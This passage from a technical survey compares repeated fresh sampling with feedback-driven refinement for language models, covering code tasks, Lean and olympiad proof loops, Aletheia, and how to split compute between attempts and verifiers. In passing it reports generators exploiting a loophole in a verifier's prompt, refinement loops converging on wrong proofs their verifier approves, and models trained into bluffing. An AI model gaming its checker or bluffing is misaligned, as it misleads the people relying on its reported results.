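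The remaining explanation is that earlier attempts reduce exploration. Sequential solutions were more alike than parallel ones in every model that Gu and colleagues measured. When the prompt included the last solution, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs had an average similarity of 0.963, compared with 0.877 when it did not (1 means identical). The model also reasoned for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average when given a long history of solutions. In Qwen3-14B, Gu and colleagues found attention patterns that link each part of the new answer to the matching part of earlier answers, a known mechanism for copying text.

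This is good evidence that the reasoning narrows, but similarity alone can't show that narrowing causes the failures. Some of these chains contained correct solutions, and repeating a correct solution does no harm. The stronger evidence is that most of the gap remained with shared selection and with unrelated text.

Better feedback did help sequential sampling. In the ordinary programming experiment, models saw errors only from a few public tests, so a program could pass those and still be wrong. When Gu and colleagues also supplied errors from the hidden tests, sequential sampling caught up with parallel sampling for two of three models, but did not clearly overtake it. Hidden tests are not available in real use.

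### Using earlier attempts to explore

Earlier outputs can also widen a search if the model has to avoid them. In *The Road Less Traveled*, Kang and Zhang (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to name places in China and collected 500 answers in each of three ways. The model named 11 different places when each answer came from a separate request, 22 when it had to list five different places per response, and 80 when it had to list ten. Independent attempts all come from the same distribution, so they keep returning the model's most likely answers.

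Kang and Zhang also used the idea to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. For tasks with long written solutions, such as mathematics, the model wrote several short sketches of a method, each different from those before it. It then developed each sketch into a solution without seeing the other solutions. The sketches let the model avoid old ideas without giving it a full solution to copy. For tasks that take a series of actions, the model proposed several different actions at each step. On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, training with these actions raised the success rate from 9% to 34%, compared with 16% for a standard training method.

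Telling a model to try something different isn't always enough, as the repeated Bellman–Ford submissions in the algorithm experiment showed. In that experiment, however, the failed program was in the conversation.

Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a partial restart on puzzles where the solver must work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another from a few examples. In their basic system, several copies of DeepSeek V3.2, with thinking off, describe possible patterns, and another copy writes a program and revises it when it fails on the examples. That system solved 57.5% of 400 puzzles with two answers allowed per puzzle. A second version, which could also send out new copies with a summary of what had failed to look for other patterns, solved 67.25%.

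The second version scored 9.75 points higher than the first but cost $0.62 per puzzle instead of $0.25. Revising a program can't fix it when the first idea about the rule is wrong, and refinement contributed very little in the basic system. Removing the feedback from failed examples lowered that system's score by only 0.75 points.

### When refinement did better

Wu and Raghunathan reached the opposite result with self-trained verification. They compared r rounds of refinement with r + 1 fresh attempts, so that both methods produced the same number of solutions. For fresh attempts, the system returned a solution that the verifier accepted, or a random one if the verifier accepted none. Refinement did better for the original Qwen3-8B and for the generator they had trained inside the loop. Fresh attempts did better for the generator trained only with ordinary reinforcement learning. The trained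 verifier improved both methods for all three generators.

Wu and Raghunathan attribute the exception to ordinary training, which rewarded only the first attempt, so the generator never learned to use feedback. This can't be the full explanation, because the original Qwen3-8B hadn't trained in the loop either. Ordinary training may have weakened an ability the model already had. Liu and colleagues found that training on single attempts makes models repeat wrong answers, which supports this possibility.

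The choice of checker may explain much of the conflict with the Lean results. Lean recognizes any valid proof, so every fresh attempt is another chance to succeed. Wu and Raghunathan's system relied on a fallible verifier, which limits what fresh attempts can achieve. Suppose 5% of attempts at a problem are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones. With an oracle, 21 fresh attempts would succeed 66% of the time. With this verifier, the chance that an accepted attempt is correct is:

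(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 19%

Making more fresh attempts can't raise that figure, because they all come from the same distribution. Refinement can raise it if later attempts are correct more often than the first. Refinement is therefore more useful when there's no reliable checker, provided the feedback is good enough to improve the attempts.

Refinement also didn't narrow the search in Wu and Raghunathan's strongest system, which combined the trained verifier with the generator trained in the loop. Its pass@k generally rose over the first ten rounds. For large k, it then peaked and declined, and the peak came later on harder problems.

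Their comparison matched the number of solutions but not the number of tokens. Refinement processed more text for the same number of attempts because its prompts also contain the previous solution and the feedback.

### Which differences matter

These studies used different kinds of feedback. A compiler error shows where checking stopped, while a written diagnosis can explain that the whole method is unsuitable. Even so, written diagnoses may not have improved repair in Lean, since Qwen's written critiques of its failed proofs did no better than plain retrying, and neither did self-diagnosis in small code models. Refinement did win with written feedback from a verifier trained for the job, but it also won for the original Qwen3-8B.

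Another possible explanation is that Li and Li's models wrote their proofs without a long chain of reasoning first. A model that examined the failed proof at length might copy less of it. Gu and colleagues' models did reason first and still fell behind, so thinking alone doesn't remove the problem, though it may reduce it. None of these studies tested the same repair prompts with thinking mode on and off.

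Training the generator seems to matter more. Refinement beat resampling when the model was trained inside the loop, but lost when it was trained on first attempts alone. This is the cleanest comparison available because it uses two versions of the same model with the same verifier method, but it covers only one 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics.

None of the studies gave a generator a trained verifier's diagnosis without also showing it the failed attempt. In Wu and Raghunathan's test of written feedback with correct verdicts, the generator saw its previous solution in every condition. Some of the 5.2-point gain from untrained feedback could therefore be recovery from anchoring on that solution, as some of Qwen's gain from compiler errors was.

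### Dividing a budget

With a generator that hasn't trained on feedback, these results suggest the following procedure:

1. **Measure fresh attempts first.** Try several wordings of the prompt on a sample of problems, and record how success grows with the number of attempts and tokens. The wording alone tripled Qwen's score in Lean, so feedback should have to beat a good prompt.
2. **Test the diagnosis without the failed attempt.** Run the same number of attempts with a diagnosis from a different problem as a control. If the wrong diagnosis works as well, the verifier's explanation isn't contributing anything.
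3. **Add the failed attempt only if it improves the result.** This is most likely when the attempt needs a local correction, such as new syntax, or when the generator has trained on refinement.
4. **Restart when attempts repeat.** Compare each attempt with all the earlier ones, ignoring comments and spacing, and clear the context at the first exact repeat. For near-copies, a similarity threshold can do the same job. If the new prompt needs some record of the failure, a short note of the methods already tried gives the model less to copy than the full attempt.

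Nobody has tested that exact restart rule, but it would lose only the context, because a repeated program or proof will normally fail the same check again. The Lean results suggest that keeping the context was harmful. Some systems for competition mathematics also clear the context between rounds.

Li and Li's token counts show how much the choice between repairing an attempt and starting afresh can matter. The table breaks down a budget of 200,000 tokens per problem for Qwen, counting both what it reads and what it writes.

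| | Fresh attempts | Repair with failed proofs and errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per attempt | 115 | 9,144 |
| Tokens written per attempt | 2,696 | 1,640 |
| Total per attempt | 2,811 | 10,784 |
| Attempts within the budget | 71 | 18 or 19 |
| Problems solved | 63.1% | 37.2% |

The number of repair attempts is estimated from the average cost, and the true number is a little higher because early prompts are shorter. Repair trails by 25.9 points (interval 2.4 to 50.4), although a stricter test leaves some doubt (p = 0.066). Keeping only the errors trails by 6.8 points (interval from 26.1 behind to 10.9 ahead). For DeepSeek-Prover, repair with the same budget trails by 73.5 points (interval 53.5 to 89.8).

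Counting every token equally puts repair at a disadvantage, because reading text usually takes less compute than writing it. If only written tokens count, Qwen can make about seven fresh attempts or 12 repairs with 20,000 tokens. The two methods are then about level, with repair 0.4 points behind (interval from 19.2 behind to 17.7 ahead). DeepSeek-Prover's repairs still trail its fresh attempts by 28.2 points (15.2 to 43.0) with 5,000 written tokens. At Qwen's average token counts, a repair uses as much of the budget as a fresh attempt when a read token counts for about 12% of a written one. If read tokens count for more than that, a repair has to succeed more often than a fresh attempt to be worth running. If all tokens count equally and success is rare, it has to succeed about 3.8 times as often.

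Writing a diagnosis takes much more compute than producing a compiler error, which takes almost none. The tool-using verifier in *AgentV-RL* used 8,349 tokens per check, enough for Qwen to make three more fresh attempts at a Lean proof. An attempt guided by such a check would use about four times as many tokens as an unguided one, even with the failed proof left out of the prompt.

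## Running many rounds: competition and research mathematics

A model can fail a hard problem because it runs out of reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the leading models of 2025, could use at most 32,768 of them on a single request. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, found that its first attempt at an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problem almost always used them all. Another round gives such a model more reasoning tokens as well as a diagnosis, so running many rounds may help even if the diagnosis adds little.

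### Five of six olympiad problems

Huang and Yang's loop uses one model for every job, with a different prompt for each:

1. The generator writes a solution. Its prompt asks for a fully justified proof or, failing that, for partial results instead of a guess.
2. The model reviews its solution and improves it, using a second allowance of reasoning.
3. A self-verifier checks every step and writes a diagnosis, which Huang and Yang call a bug report.
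4. In an optional step, the model reviews the bug report and deletes any mistaken complaints.
5. The generator revises the solution in view of the report, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The loop accepts a solution that passes the verifier five times, and gives up if serious faults persist.

The bug report quotes each faulty passage and labels it a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error is a false statement or a fallacy, such as concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. The verifier skips the steps that depend on it. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be true but lacks a full argument. The verifier assumes the conclusion and checks the rest. The verifier's prompt forbids repairs, so the generator has to find the correction itself, as in the algorithm experiment.

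With this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. For comparison, Huang and Yang cite tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competitions. In those tests, each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem and picked the one it judged best. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

The two methods had very different budgets, however. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of about 20 rounds each and up to 100 runs per problem, which could add up to thousands of requests. The comparison therefore shows that the models could produce far better proofs than their best single attempts suggested, but not that diagnosis beats the same amount of resampling. MathArena later confirmed the improvement by running the published code on a university competition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored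 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it. Shao and colleagues' model also wrote better proofs when it could revise them up to seven times, though their own verifier scored them.

In early runs, Gemini received hints for two of the IMO problems, to use induction on one and coordinates on the other. It later solved both without hints, using more computation. Those hints shortened the search, whereas the hints in the algorithm experiment led the model to algorithms it had never recovered without them.

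None of the three models solved the sixth problem, which was about covering a grid with tiles. Gemini's attempted proof assumed that every tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares. A tile that spans several rows can be to the left of one uncovered square and to the right of another, so the proof fails.

### When repairs outnumber new mistakes

A round can also do harm by turning a correct solution into a wrong one. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, weigh the two effects with a Markov chain, a model of a process whose next state depends only on its current one. In each round, a wrong solution becomes right with probability a, and a right one becomes wrong with probability b. If sₙ is the chance that the solution is right after n rounds, then:

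sₙ₊₁ = (1 − b)sₙ + a(1 − sₙ)

The chance stops changing when gains and losses cancel, at L = a/(a + b). Starting from s₀, it approaches that limit as follows:

sₙ = L + (s₀ − L)(1 − a − b)ⁿ

Suppose a = 0.05 and b = 0.02. Over many rounds, the chance that the current solution is correct approaches 0.05/0.07, or 71%. If the loop starts with a wrong solution, that chance is 37% after 10 rounds, 55% after 20 and 68% after 40. If it starts with a solution that has a 90% chance of being correct, the chance falls to 76% after 20 rounds. Long loops are therefore best suited to problems that the model usually gets wrong. An oracle that stops the loop at the first correct solution makes b zero. Starting from a wrong solution, this raises the chance after 20 rounds from 55% to 64%, and the limit becomes 100%.

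The verifier's accuracy matters here only through its effect on a and b. A loop with an unreliable verifier can still end up mostly right if a is larger than b. Even if b is larger, a vote over many loops may find the right answer, because correct solutions all give the same answer while wrong ones often differ.

All of this assumes that a and b stay constant. Liu, Zheng and colleagues' prompts help keep them constant, because the generator sees only the problem, its current solution and the latest check. In a loop that keeps its whole history, such as Zhao and colleagues', thought collapse would probably lower a as failures accumulate.

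Some errors are easier to repair than others, and a short prompt doesn't solve this problem. Suppose half of the loops contain an error that each round repairs with probability 0.1, and the other half contain one that no round can repair. The average value of a is 0.05 in the first round. If the loops never lose a correct solution, the formula with a = 0.05 predicts that 64% will be right after 20 rounds. The true figure is 44%, because the loops that remain wrong are increasingly the ones with the unrepairable error. It can never pass 50%, however many rounds are run.

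Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested long loops on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The model had failed nine of these problems even by majority vote over 128 separate attempts. The researchers ran 64 loops of up to 80 rounds on each of the nine. A vote over the answers from the last ten rounds of every loop gave the right answer to five of them.

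| Problem | Correct in separate attempts | Correct in the last ten rounds | Vote correct after looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon | 18.1% | 80.2% | Yes |
| Circles in a triangle | 6.3% | 65.3% | Yes |
| Sequence of fractions | 7.5% | 40.2% | Yes |
| Regions of a disk | 7.5% | 20.0% | Yes |
| Distances in a pentagon | 0% | 25.2% | Yes |
| Minimum of a function | 3.8% | 6.3% | No |
| Rectangles in a 12-sided figure | 0.6% | 0.2% | No |
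| Triples of integers | 0.6% | 0% | No |
| Crossings of two graphs | 0% | 0% | No |

A vote over more separate attempts would probably not have solved these problems, since the most popular answer would still have been wrong. Refinement changed which answer was most popular but hardly changed coverage. Separate attempts had produced a correct answer at least once for seven of the nine problems. The last ten rounds of the loops also did so for seven, with the pentagon problem replacing the triples problem.

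The pentagon problem is the best evidence that long loops can reach something new. The 128 failed attempts make a success rate above about 2% unlikely, yet a quarter of the loops' final answers were right. But the loops made thousands of attempts at the problem, and Liu, Zheng and colleagues didn't test whether the same number of fresh attempts would have produced a correct answer.

Over all 60 problems, looping raised average accuracy from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 competition and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 one. The stopping rules made a large difference on the nine hard problems. Under Huang and Yang's rules, which had worked for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, a loop accepted an answer after five passes in a row and gave up after ten failures in a row. With these rules, the model solved only two of the nine. Some loops accepted a wrong answer, but more often they gave up too early.

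### Loops that settle on a wrong proof

Some wrong proofs are so persuasive that a is close to zero. Dang and colleagues use the term "cognitive well" for cases where the loop settles on a flawed proof that both the generator and the verifier rate as basically correct. They suspect that refinement itself causes this. Each revision addresses the verifier's latest objections, so the proof gradually loses the faults that the verifier can detect, while its central idea may still be wrong.

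Huang and Yang's own loop had this problem on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, a set of 30 olympiad-style proof problems. Dang and colleagues cite the benchmark's makers, who found that on 28 of the problems the loop produced a proof that its own verifier gave full marks in five separate checks. Most of these proofs were completely wrong. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the loop scored only 24%.

Huang and Yang had written, from experience rather than measurement, that their verifier seldom missed a critical error and that a few more checks would very likely catch one it had missed. Repeating a check helps only if the verifier misses errors partly at random, and these five checks used the same model and prompt on the same proof. Dang and colleagues also found that the generator was exploiting a loophole in the verifier's prompt, so a better prompt might have prevented some of the failures.

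A loop can also stall while the verifier is still finding real flaws. Dang and colleagues call this a cognitive plateau, where the generator can't fix all the flaws and its marks stay level. Marks are a poor guide to progress anyway, because a verifier that can't solve the problem can't tell how serious a gap is, and a promising new idea may lose marks by exposing new difficulties.

To address this, they test the doubtful claims separately from the proof. Four generators work on the problem, and a proof must earn full marks in three separate checks. If none does, the model picks out the claims that the best proofs depend on and writes each claim and its negation as new problems. Fresh copies of the generator and verifier, which don't see the failed proof, then try to prove both versions. The next group of generators receives whatever they prove, along with earlier proofs and feedback. One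 generator in the group gets none of this material, so that at least one attempt isn't anchored to earlier work.

The tiling problem shows why this could work. The claim that every tile lies on one side of the uncovered squares is easy to overlook in a long proof, but when it is posed as a separate question, one counterexample is enough to refute it. A proof of the negation also shows the generator that the whole plan has failed, which a list of local faults may not.

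The table gives scores on the same 30 problems and the cost per problem at January 2026 prices. The scores come from an automatic grader that has reference solutions. In the rows with two runs, the model chooses between the results in a further request.

| Loop | Model | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Yang | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | $371 |
| Dang and colleagues, one run | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.8% | $20 |
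| Dang and colleagues, two runs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | $41 |
| Dang and colleagues, one run | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.6% | $3 |
| Dang and colleagues, two runs | Gemini 3.0 Flash | 52.4% | $6 |
| Dang and colleagues, one run | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 57.9% | $16 |
| Dang and colleagues, two runs | Gemini 3.0 Pro | 64.8% | $31 |

In their main result, Dang and colleagues scored 67.1% using Gemini 3.0 Pro, at about $31 per problem. They estimate that Shao and colleagues' system, which scored 61.9%, could cost up to $3,000 per problem.

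The automatic grader gave Huang and Yang's loop 44.3%, while human experts gave it 24%. A proof refined to satisfy one language model may also satisfy another, even one that has the reference solution. Dang and colleagues saw no such gap for their own proofs, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro their expert-graded score was more than double Huang and Yang's. The two systems differ in their prompts and search as well as in how they treat doubtful claims, so the higher score can't be attributed to the fresh context alone. A later version of *Escaping the Cognitive Well* reports 87.6% at about $9 per problem, with the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro.

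### Aletheia and the option of not answering

Google DeepMind's Aletheia applies a similar loop to research. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, all built on Gemini: a Generator that proposes a solution, a Verifier that checks it in ordinary language, and a Reviser that corrects it. The loop repeats until the Verifier approves a solution or the attempts run out. The system can also search the web, which reduced invented references but left subtler errors, such as crediting a real paper with a result it doesn't contain.

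The Verifier receives the finished solution without the reasoning that led to it. Feng, Trinh and colleagues observed that a model given only its final output often recognizes flaws it overlooked while writing. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning may misleadingly support a wrong conclusion, or that training may reward bluffing.

If the loop ends without approval, Aletheia returns no solution. How much an approved solution is worth depends heavily on the problems.

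| Problems | Answered | Correct among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-ProofBench Advanced | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |
| PhD-level exercises | Under 60% | Over 82% |
| Open problems posed by Paul Erdős | 212 of 700 | 31.5%, or 6.5% as intended |
| FirstProof, version A | 6 of 10 | 4 of 6 |
| FirstProof, version B | 6 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

The Erdős problems were the hardest test of the Verifier because so few attempts were likely to be correct. Aletheia declined 70% of the problems and approved 212 answers. Mathematicians could judge 200 of these, and found 137, about two-thirds, fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid only under a reading of the question that Erdős can't have meant, often a trivial one. Only 13 correctly answered the intended question, and several of those were already in the literature. Aletheia ran on a weaker version of Gemini in this test than in the others.

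FirstProof was a set of ten questions from mathematicians' own unpublished research, released in February 2026 with a deadline eight days later. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of the agent on different Gemini models, and both answered the same six questions. A majority of the experts consulted judged the better answer to each question correct, though two of seven dissented on Problem 8. The researchers used their own expertise to choose the better answers, so the two versions' separate scores of four and five are a better guide for a user without that expertise.

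Problem 7 shows the value and the risk of a long loop. It took at least ten times as much computation as Aletheia's earlier problems, partly because candidate proofs needed more exchanges with the Verifier. Version B's proof was correct, but Version A's had a critical flaw. It used a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without the finiteness condition the rule requires. In a final check, Gemini had labeled that proof "fixable" and revised it, but the flaw remained.

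Two comparisons with Gemini Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel, give some evidence of how much Aletheia's separate Verifier contributes. On the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered as intended, Deep Think solved eight with the same base model and twice the computation. This comparison favors Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had solved. The benchmarks are a fairer test, and Aletheia beat Deep Think on them at every level of computation tested, although Aletheia's designers couldn't control its computation exactly. Neither comparison separates the effect of the Verifier's explanations from the effects of its verdicts or the option to decline.

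Feng, Jung and colleagues argue that many researchers would accept fewer answers in exchange for more reliable ones, since experts have little time to check proofs. Anthropic's *Math Olympiad*, a plugin for its Claude models, makes the same tradeoff: it sends proofs to verifiers with a fresh context and is designed to abstain rather than bluff.

### Formal checks and the proofs of November 2026

The best-known AI proofs of late 2026 have a different kind of checker. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files without errors and confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He then checked the proof with Lean's kernel,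 the core program that checks each step, and with a second kernel that other programmers had written independently, and neither reported any errors.

These checks apply only to the finished proof, so they don't show what feedback Claude received while searching for it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites reporting that Alpöge guided the model through months of repeated work, so at least some of the direction came from an expert.

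A proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture appeared the same month. The conjecture implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the startup's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice. PSI's announcement says Lean did the checking but doesn't describe how the system handled failed attempts. This proof and Alpöge's show that AI systems can sustain very long searches, but they aren't evidence about what written diagnoses contribute.

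Formal checking matters for this conjecture because people, too, can mistake a wrong proof for a correct one. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be wrong.

Written diagnosis has a clearer role in some other recent work. Torres describes how readers used AI models to examine a human mathematician's finished 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis and reported problems within hours. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which covers olympiad training for the open Nemotron models, describes a loop in which the generator receives earlier solutions with their evaluations and is prompted to fix the faults, reuse promising ideas, or do both.

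The two kinds of check can also work together. A proof that Lean accepts may still prove a different statement from the original problem, or leave out part of the written argument. For the 2026 IMO, *Magenta* (2026) therefore added a language model that compares the original problem and the written solution with the Lean version. A solution counted as complete only if it passed both checks.

Many results still lack formal proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that OpenAI's results on ten open problems in August 2026 all came with Lean certificates. But when the company released 722 manuscripts from the about 4,000 problems its model had attempted, about half were still unverified.

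## Deciding when to accept an answer

When an answer comes without a formal proof, the user has to decide how much to trust the verifier's approval. As the earlier example of 1,000 attempts showed, that depends on both the verifier's accuracy and how often the generator is right.

### Why more sampling doesn't help

Let p be the generator's success rate on a problem, t the verifier's true accept rate and f its false accept rate. An attempt is correct and passes the check with probability pt. It is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)f. Therefore:

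share of accepted answers that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

A verifier with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. If the generator is right 20% of the time, 69% of the accepted answers are correct (0.18 / 0.26). If it is right 1% of the time, 8% of them are correct (0.009 / 0.108).

Making more attempts can't raise this share, because each new attempt has the same chances as the first. More attempts only make it likelier that the verifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that an attempt passes, then:

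chance of returning a correct answer after N attempts = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the share pt/s is a ceiling. The table applies the formula to the generator that is right 1% of the time.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer, with an oracle | Correct answer, with the verifier | Wrong answer, with the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
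| 10 | 9.6% | 5.7% | 62.4% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.3% | 91.4% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 8.3% | 91.7% |

Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, prove that the first acceptance takes 1/s attempts on average, or about nine here. Their results also imply that checking improves on a single unchecked attempt by p(1 − p)(t − f)/s, the verifier gain that Lu and colleagues measured.

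### Weak models and weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) described this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when repeated sampling had raised hopes that weak models could match strong ones. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with the original tests as the verifier. They then ran the accepted programs on much larger test suites to see which were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program converted every number to an integer but passed because the original tests contained only integers.

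The weaker the model, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. For some models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no amount of sampling could make these models match a single GPT-4o attempt.

Tests can still catch a larger share of a weak model's mistakes than of a strong model's. On HumanEval, Iyengar found a false accept rate of 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. But a strong model makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose the tests accept every correct program, and the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. With those false accept rates, 97% of the strong model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 88% of the weak model's.

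Stroebl and colleagues also accounted for the harm a wrong program does to its user. They gave 1 point for a correct program, 0 if no program passed, and a penalty for a wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even when the score ignored computation. The models solved the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks, where more of the accepted programs were wrong.

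More generally, if a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right one does good, accepting an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being correct is above c/(1 + c). When c = 4, that threshold is 80%. With the verifier in the earlier example, accepted answers reach it only if the generator is right in at least 31% of its attempts.

### What a second check adds

The effect of another check is easy to calculate with odds. With p = 0.01, there is 1 correct attempt for every 99 wrong ones. A check multiplies the odds by t/f, which is 9 here, so the odds become 9 to 99, or 8%. A second, independent check makes them 81 to 99, or 45%, and a third makes them 729 to 99, or 88%. Each added check also rejects some correct answers. Two checks accept 81% of correct answers and three accept 73%, so the generator needs more attempts.

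The difference t − f, known as Youden's index, doesn't show this improvement, because it is 0.80 for both one check (0.9 − 0.1) and two (0.81 − 0.01). The ratio t/f is therefore a better way to compare verifiers when correct answers are rare.

If both checks accept exactly the same answers, the second leaves the share of correct answers at 8%. Partial overlap is almost as bad. If half of the false accepts are answers that every check accepts, and the other errors are independent, two checks raise the share to only 13%.

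Iyengar measured the overlap with eight language models as judges. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight. The experiment compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote over nine such calls. Voting makes the more common verdict on each answer more likely, so it lowers the ceiling when it increases false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts.

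On MATH-500, the vote raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. It lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, though the average ceiling and the final success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised it for correct ones. With 64 attempts per question, the success rate rose by 4.8 points.

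### When approval rises without correctness

A verifier's acceptance is harder to interpret in a loop, because revising an attempt to satisfy the verifier can raise the false accept rate, as in the loops that settled on a wrong proof.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, relate approval to correctness as follows:

share accepted = f + (t − f) × share correct

The acceptance rate alone can't show whether a loop is producing more correct answers or its verifier is accepting more wrong ones. Suppose 20% of attempts are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct attempts (t = 0.9) and 10% of incorrect ones (f = 0.1). It then accepts 26% of all attempts. If it accepts 50% some rounds later, and t and f haven't changed, half of the attempts are now correct. But acceptance would also reach 50% if f had risen to 0.4 and still only 20% of attempts were correct.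 The share of accepted answers that are correct would then have fallen from 69% to 36%.

Wu and Raghunathan observed this kind of inflation with an untrained Qwen3-8B verifier, whose scores rose over the rounds while accuracy stagnated. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by their self-trained verifier were about three to five times as likely to be correct. The solutions it accepted also became more reliable as the loop continued and accepted more of them. Fresh attempts at a single problem can't produce that increase, so the revisions probably made later attempts more likely to be correct.

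A verifier can also send back a correct answer, and the revision can make it wrong. Wu, Shen and colleagues therefore stop when another revision is no longer worthwhile, which happens once the current answer's chance of being correct reaches a/(a + b). Here a is the chance that a revision fixes a wrong answer, and b is the chance that it breaks a right one. Over many revisions, the chance of being correct approaches this same value. They estimate the current answer's chance of being correct from eight verifier votes per round, and a and b from at most 300 labeled pairs of answers before and after revision.

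Tests of the rule used Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school mathematics and included a stress test with deliberately mismatched prompts. In the stress test, accuracy was 70.0% without revision, 11.6% after five compulsory revisions and 72.2% with the rule. The rule's small lead over no revision could be due to chance. Under favorable conditions, five revisions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, while the rule stopped revision too early and reached 84.5%.

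The rule failed when the votes carried almost no information. In a test with Llama-3-8B, t − f was only 0.03, and accuracy fell from 80.3% without revision to 22.3% with the rule. A cruder method, which replaced an answer only if the new one received at least five more of the eight votes than the old one, kept accuracy at 79.3%.

### A program that passed every test

Test suites can accept wrong programs too, and the majority-vote program from the algorithm experiment shows how. It looked for the element that fills more than half of a list. The program computed up to 64 positions from a fixed starting number, 42. For each position, it counted how often the element there occurred in the whole list, and returned that element if the count was above half.

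According to a comment in the code, each position has a better than even chance of holding the majority element, so the probability that 64 positions all miss it is below 2⁻⁶⁴. That would be true if the positions were random, but the program checks the same ones for every list of a given length. Someone could build a list of 200 elements with other values in those positions, of which there are at most 64, and the majority element everywhere else, and the program would return nothing. An ordinary test list is very unlikely to have this pattern, so adding more ordinary tests would hardly help.

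Zhao and colleagues excluded false passes and found that, without hints, Gemma-4-12B failed this task in all 128 trials and recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms overall. A single false pass in those trials would have raised the total to 12.

Coverage is especially sensitive to false accepts because one is enough to count a problem as solved. If each trial on an unsolved problem had a 1% chance of a false accept, 128 trials would have a 72% chance of producing at least one. Showing that diagnosis lets a model solve new problems therefore requires carefully checking the first success on each problem.

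### Dividing compute between attempts and checks

Iyengar proposes a method for planning the budget from a small pilot, usually 32 labeled attempts per task on a sample of tasks. It estimates how often each generator succeeds, how often the verifier errs and how strongly the errors overlap, then predicts the result of each way of dividing the budget. On tasks outside the pilot, its choices came within 0.8 points of the best division in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

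When judge calls and attempts counted equally toward the compute budget, checking each attempt once was nearly the best choice on MATH-500 but scored 2.6 points below the best on GPQA. Always checking nine times scored 1.7 points below the best on MATH-500 and 3.8 below on GPQA. Nine checks had helped on GPQA when the number of attempts was fixed, but under a fixed budget they leave less compute for attempts.

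A verifier can also lower the success rate when the agent gets only one attempt. On a set of real software issues, a coding agent resolved 32.5% with one attempt. Filtering those attempts with a verifier reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and nothing replaced them. The planner used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

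Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide a budget among many problems. When the number of attempts is fixed in advance, increasing a problem's share from k attempts to k + 1 raises its chance of being solved by p(1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. This gain is small when p is close to zero or when the first k attempts will almost certainly include a success. Giving the most attempts to the hardest problems therefore works badly when many of them have almost no chance of being solved.

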